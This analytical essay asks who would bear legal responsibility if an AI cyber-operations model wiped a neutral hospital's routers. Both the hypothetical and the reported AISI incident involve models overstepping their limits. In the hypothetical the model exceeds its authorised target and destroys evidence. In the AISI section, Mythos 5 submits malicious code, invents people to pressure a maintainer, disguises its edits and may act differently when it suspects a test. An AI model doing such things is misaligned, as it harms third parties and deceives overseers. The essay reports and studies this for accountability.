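One night the agency's military duty officer orders a run against a telephone network in a hostile country. The vendor's operations engineer starts the customised model and monitors it. The telephone company also carries data for a hospital in a neighbouring country that has no part in the dispute. The model follows that connection and wipes a group of routers to remove evidence of the intrusion. The hospital loses its network for nine hours, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another hospital.

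Several people contributed to the harm, though nobody ordered the model to wipe anything. Two weeks before the run, the safeguards engineer raised the threshold at which a classifier blocks destructive commands, and the mission manager signed the change without being able to explain it. The applications engineer's standing instructions did not tell the model to stop when it left the named network. During the run, the operations engineer saw an unfamiliar address on the screen and let the model continue.

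### Criminal charges

The engineers worked in the United States, so ordinary federal criminal law applies to them. The most relevant statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers damage to many foreign computers as well as American ones. It exempts the lawfully authorised activities of American intelligence agencies, so a prosecutor would first have to show that the run exceeded its authority. The duty officer's order would help show this, because it named the telephone network and not the hospital.

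Intent is the bigger obstacle. The act's main damage offences require a person to damage a computer intentionally, or to break into it intentionally and cause damage as a result. An operations engineer who did not recognise the hospital's address probably did neither. One who recognised the hospital and let the run continue would be at much greater risk of prosecution. The safeguards engineer, who changed a setting two weeks earlier with a manager's signature, would be very hard to charge.

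Two other laws can apply when a vendor sends engineers abroad. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act lets federal prosecutors charge contractors who commit serious crimes overseas while supporting the Defense Department's mission. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the armed forces, also covers civilians who accompany a force in the field, but only during a declared war or a contingency operation, a legal category that includes many undeclared conflicts. Neither would normally apply to an engineer working in Maryland. Counsel should check the current text of both statutes.

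Prosecutors have occasionally won convictions against contractors, though they charged none over the abuses at Abu Ghraib. In 2006 a federal jury found David Passaro, who worked for the CIA, guilty of assaulting an Afghan prisoner who later died. Guards from the security company Blackwater killed at least 14 civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Their lawyers argued that the statute used to charge them for crimes abroad did not cover them because they worked for the State Department. Juries convicted four guards, and President Trump pardoned all four in 2020. These men had used physical violence, which is much easier to connect to a defendant than harm from a badly chosen model threshold.

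The duty officer could be easier to punish than the AI company's engineer. Military law makes even careless neglect of duty an offence, so a court martial could convict an officer who failed to supervise the model's run. The engineer may have understood the danger better but has committed no equivalent crime.

The hospital's own country could charge the engineer too, and its courts would not have to accept an American order as a defence. But the country would need to identify the engineer and gain custody, and the United States is unlikely to help with either. The engineer might still have to avoid travelling to some countries for years.

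### Whom the victims can sue

A suit by the patient's family against the US government would almost certainly fail. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. Government employees are also personally protected from negligence suits over acts within their jobs, but contractors are not. The vendor and its engineers are therefore the obvious defendants, even for a decision that an official approved.

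Until June 2026, the family might also have sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring some claims under international law in American courts. Three Iraqis whom soldiers had abused at Abu Ghraib used it against CACI, the company that supplied interrogators there. They alleged that the interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" detainees for questioning, but not that CACI's employees had touched them.

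They sued in 2008. The first trial ended without a verdict in 2024, and later that year a second jury awarded each of them $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in total. In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the award by two votes to one in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026).

The Iraqis' victory lasted five months. In June the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems v. Doe*. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) explains that the decision closed the statute to modern human rights claims. At most, foreigners can still sue over three eighteenth-century offences: violating a safe conduct, infringing an ambassador's rights, and piracy. The Iraqis argued that CACI had acted like pirates because it sought profit through cruelty without any sovereign's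 permission. On 28 August, the appeals court ordered the case dismissed in a second opinion also called *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026). A concurring judge wrote that piracy requires robbery on the high seas.

The dismissal removed the legal basis for the claim 18 years after the suit began, but it did not clear CACI of the conduct the jury had found. The Iraqis had also brought claims under state law but dropped them before trial. The family of the hospital patient would now have to start with state law, probably by suing the vendor for negligence.

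### The defences a vendor could raise

Contractors have long argued that they should not be liable for doing what the government told them to do. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away part of a family's land. The company was not liable, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had carried it out.

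*Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) extended the idea to equipment. A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required it to open outward. The Court ruled that federal law overrides a state-law claim over the design of military equipment if:

1. the government approved precise specifications
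2. the equipment conformed to them
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers in the specifications.

The Court contrasted the helicopter with an air conditioner. If the government specifies only how much cooling it wants, state law still applies, because the manufacturer can meet the contract and also include a safety feature that state law requires.

Lower courts went much further for contractors in war zones. In *Saleh v. Titan Corp.* (2009), another case about Abu Ghraib, the D.C. Circuit blocked state-law claims against contractors who were integrated into combat activities under military command. The rule applied whether or not the military had ordered the abuse or known about it. Under that rule, a vendor would gain more protection the more closely its staff worked with a combat unit.

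### What the Supreme Court changed in 2026

The Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on 22 April 2026. Fluor provided logistics at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. In 2016, a man working there for its subcontractor built a bomb and blew himself up, killing five people and wounding 17, including Winston Hencely, a soldier who had stopped to question him. The Army found that Fluor had let the man borrow tools he did not need and move around the base unescorted, against its rules.

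Fluor argued that nobody could sue it under state law over combat activities under military command. The Court disagreed, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct in question. A contractor can still raise the defence when a claim in effect challenges the military's own decision. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* quotes the view that contractors will now have to show a "close link" between their conduct and a specific federal policy. The Court returned the case to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor must pay.

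In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito objected that such trials draw judges and juries into military decisions. Fluor planned to blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base, and might demand secret documents and question commanders about their choices. An AI vendor would probably similarly blame the official who approved the threshold. The majority replied that Congress can choose to protect contractors, as it has for companies that tested atomic weapons. Alito's concern is serious for classified work, but a blanket rule against such suits would also protect a vendor that ignored the agency's orders.

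The other ruling, *GEO Group v. Menocal*, concerned a private immigration detention company. Detainees sued it over forced labour and pay of a dollar a day. According to the Federalist Society, the trial court found that the immigration agency had neither directed nor required GEO to compel the work or limit the pay. GEO wanted to appeal before trial.

On 25 February the Court unanimously refused. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's reason, that *Yearsley* provides "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit". A vendor that loses this argument early must therefore normally finish the case before it can appeal. That gives the victims a chance to obtain documents and question engineers, and the vendor a reason to settle. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day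 Forced Labor Case* reports that Kagan also wrote that the defence "will never shield unlawful conduct".

Together these rulings make the written order the most important document in the hospital case. The duty officer named the telephone network, so the vendor would struggle to show that the agency had authorised its engineer to continue into the hospital. Responsibility for the threshold is less clear. The vendor would resemble the helicopter manufacturer if the agency had specified 0.9 after the vendor warned that destructive commands might get through. It would resemble the maker of the air conditioner if the agency had only asked for fewer interruptions and the engineer had picked the number.

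The mission manager's signature would not necessarily count as approval under the *Boyle* defence. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), another federal appeals court held that an official who rubber-stamps a contractor's design has not approved it for that purpose. A vendor that wants the protection therefore has a reason to make sure officials understand what they sign.

The defences also conflict with the ban on contractors doing inherently governmental work. In the Abu Ghraib case, CACI cited that ban as evidence that the military must have controlled the interrogations. The appeals court's March opinion treated the argument as close to a concession that the alleged conduct was outside the contract. Similarly, if an AI vendor's engineer chose to enter the hospital's network, the engineer made a decision reserved for officials, and the vendor can hardly claim to have followed orders.

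A vendor could also argue that the engineer was the agency's "borrowed servant", meaning that the agency had taken over control from the employer and should bear the responsibility. CACI introduced an order and an organisation chart that placed its interrogators under military command, but the jury still found against it. In an earlier appeal, the court had told the trial judge to examine who controlled the interrogators in practice as well as on paper. A chart that puts a mission manager above six engineers would therefore help the vendor only if the manager really directed them.

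### State secrets

The patient's family would also need evidence, and the agency would hold most of it. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep information out of a trial if disclosure would endanger national security. The court may dismiss the case if neither side can argue it properly without the secret.

Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen who sued over alleged torture by the CIA, lost his case this way in 2007. The appeals court reasoned that the defendants could not deny the treatment, deny their part in it or justify it without revealing how the CIA gathers intelligence. The hospital case is similar because the vendor could not explain why its model was in the telephone network without confirming the operation.

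The Abu Ghraib case went to trial despite the privilege. The government withheld interrogators' names, interrogation plans and reports on the plaintiffs' sessions, and the interrogators testified by telephone under pseudonyms. CACI complained that jurors could not judge witnesses without seeing them. The Fourth Circuit accepted in March that this was a disadvantage but found that CACI could still present its defences. The court has since vacated that opinion, so it is no longer precedent.

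The plaintiffs also had an advantage that the patient's family would lack. The abuse was public, and two Army generals had published investigations that the plaintiffs could show the jury. CACI called these reports the main evidence of a conspiracy and tried to exclude them. An official inquiry can therefore make a later lawsuit possible if the government releases at least part of it in time. Many states allow only two or three years to bring an injury claim, though some start counting when the victim discovers the cause.

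### Contract penalties and dismissal

If the vendor broke a term of the contract, the agency can withhold payment, record poor performance or end the contract without going to court. But a contract that promises only "technical support" may contain no term about thresholds, and the vendor can point out that the mission manager accepted the change. CACI similarly argued in court that the government had never accused it of breaching its contracts. CACI and the government had already settled all claims from the interrogation orders.

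The government can also exclude a company from new federal awards, usually for up to three years. This step, called debarment, is meant to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers rather than to punish them. A company can often avoid it by replacing managers and improving its controls. The General Services Administration considered action against CACI in 2004 and decided not to exclude it. An agency that depends on one vendor's model has an even stronger reason to be lenient. The Pentagon did act quickly against Anthropic, but that dispute was about the company's refusal of contract terms, not harm to anyone.

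Dismissal is likely to be the fastest consequence, and engineers are likely to face it first. The agency can close the operations engineer's account the same night, and the vendor can dismiss the engineer the next morning. The mission manager, if a permanent civil servant, is normally entitled to notice, a chance to reply and an appeal, so the agency must gather evidence before dismissing them. This difference could make the engineer convenient to blame. The vendor's managers might not know whether the dismissal was fair, because the agency could refuse to tell them what happened.

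An inspector should have the agency suspend the engineer's access without treating the suspension as a finding. The engineer also needs to stay available for interviews, because it may be hard to get their account of what they saw on the screen once the vendor has dismissed them.

### Responsibility between states

The government of the hospital's country could hold the United States responsible under international law. The usual starting point is a set of articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state answers for its own officials and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A military officer ordered the run, so the engineer's private employment would not be a convincing excuse.

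Which rule the United States broke is less certain. Some governments believe that almost any unauthorised intrusion into another state's networks can violate its sovereignty, while others require serious effects or deny that a separate rule on sovereignty exists. A nine-hour hospital shutdown and a death would make a strong case for a violation under most of these views.

The main obstacles are proving who was responsible and finding a court that can hear the claim. Hackers can disguise where an attack came from, and the model had wiped the routers. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so the hospital's government would need a treaty or American consent to take the case there.

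A negotiated payment is more likely. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Eight years later, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without admitting liability. Such a payment can compensate a victim's family without revealing which engineer or official made the mistake.

### Engineers in a war

If the same operation were part of an armed conflict, the engineer's own legal position would change. Armed forces may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause sufficient harm, the harm must follow directly from the act or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part, and the person must intend to support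 one side against the other.

An engineer who steers a model into an enemy's air defences during a battle probably meets these conditions, but one who trained the general model at the company's headquarters a year earlier probably does not. Customising a model for a particular attack is harder to classify, because that work may be an integral part of the attack even if the engineer never runs the model.

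A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities can lawfully be targeted while doing so. Taking part is not automatically a war crime, but civilians lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war, so an enemy that captured them could try them as criminals for actions that a uniformed operator could lawfully take. An American reserve officer on duty would have that immunity, which is one reason to put a uniformed operator in charge of such model runs. A vendor should explain these risks to its engineers before they join a combatant command.

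These rules would probably not apply to the invented event, because the United States was not at war with either country.

### What the investigator would be missing

The table lists each person and institution in the hospital case. The last column shows the evidence that matters most and is most likely to be unavailable.

| Who | What they could face | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operations engineer | Dismissal and a negligence suit; criminal charges if they recognised the hospital | What appeared on the screen, and what the engineer understood |
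| Safeguards engineer | Dismissal and a negligence suit | Whether the old threshold would have blocked the command |
| Applications engineer | Dismissal and a negligence suit | Who decided that the model needed no instruction to stop |
| Vendor | A negligence suit, contract penalties, exclusion from new awards | What it told the agency about the risks |
| Duty officer | A reprimand or court martial | Anything the officer told the engineer aloud |
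| Mission manager | Discipline or dismissal | What the manager knew before signing |
| United States | A claim from the hospital's government | Public proof that an American agency was responsible |

The hospital could provide only a small part of this evidence. It would know when its routers failed, but not which model had entered them or what the model's instructions were. The engineers would know more but could not lawfully tell the family. That leaves the agency's inspector general, who could see both the technical records and the orders.

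### The strike on Minab

An American airstrike in Iran shows how difficult it is to assign responsibility without such records. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, the strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes how Palantir's Maven system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

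More than one of these causes could have contributed, but each points to different people. Outdated intelligence suggests a failure by those who maintained the target records. Ignored warnings suggest that someone received correct information and did not act on it. Overreliance on AI could be the fault of commanders who set the pace, officers who did not check an answer, or companies whose software made a doubtful answer look certain.

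Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). That could be true even if Maven displayed the school as a target, because software can accurately display an old record. An investigator would want to know whether the screen also showed the record's age.

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had any role in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". That report concerns the wider campaign and does not establish that Claude helped select the school as a target.

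Amodei's point about the final decision matters legally because if an officer chose the target, the strike was the military's own decision. A negligence suit against either company would then probably fail, even after the Supreme Court's ruling on Fluor. But the software or data the officer relied on could still have been faulty. To test the companies' statements, an investigator would need the target record as it stood that day, what Maven displayed, and any warnings officers received. The Pentagon controls access to most of that evidence.

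### Two inquiries into a test that went wrong

A much less harmful incident produced far better public evidence. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic.

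AISI's *Incident Report* says staff found that in 10 of 122 runs, models had taken 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

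Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. In the hospital case, too, an investigator who looks only for the person who gave the order may find that nobody did. It is more useful to ask who gave the model the access and freedom to act.

In its report, AISI accepted much of that responsibility. It had not reconsidered open internet access as models improved, had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and had not told the models to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But the model also went out of scope in some runs with the right instructions, so the faulty prompt was only a partial explanation.

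On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic published separate inquiries into the model's behaviour. AISI (2026) wanted to find out how much the model's failure to respect its limits had contributed, apart from the security weaknesses. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent problems.

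Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test. It studied the attack on the software project in detail and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both inquiries found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. This matters to an agency because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave worse in a real operation.

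The inquiries were possible because AISI had transcripts of every run, controlled the machines and knew which model and safeguards it had used. It ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, which preserved the evidence. GitHub, the website that hosts the software project, helped remove what the model had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. The work was also open enough for Anthropic and AISI to study the same events and publish different conclusions. AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each had a reason to look closely at the other's part.

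Investigators can miss incidents even when records are complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers other tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It discovered a fourth only after finding more transcripts while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

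The agency in the hospital case could use much of this method. It could preserve the exact model, instructions and thresholds, build a copy of the telephone network, and replay the run 100 times with each threshold. If the model wiped the routers in 60 replays with the new threshold and in two with the old one, the safeguards engineer's change would very probably have contributed to the harm. Investigators should not excuse harmful actions on the ground that the model identified the copy as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such actions as important evidence even in that case.

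Secrecy would make it harder to get an independent review, because the agency might prefer to investigate itself. The inspector general could bring in a cleared outside evaluator, let the vendor's cleared staff dispute the results, and send the full report to the intelligence and armed services committees. The government could also publish a version that explained the failure without identifying the original target. The patient's family would then have some official evidence to take to court.
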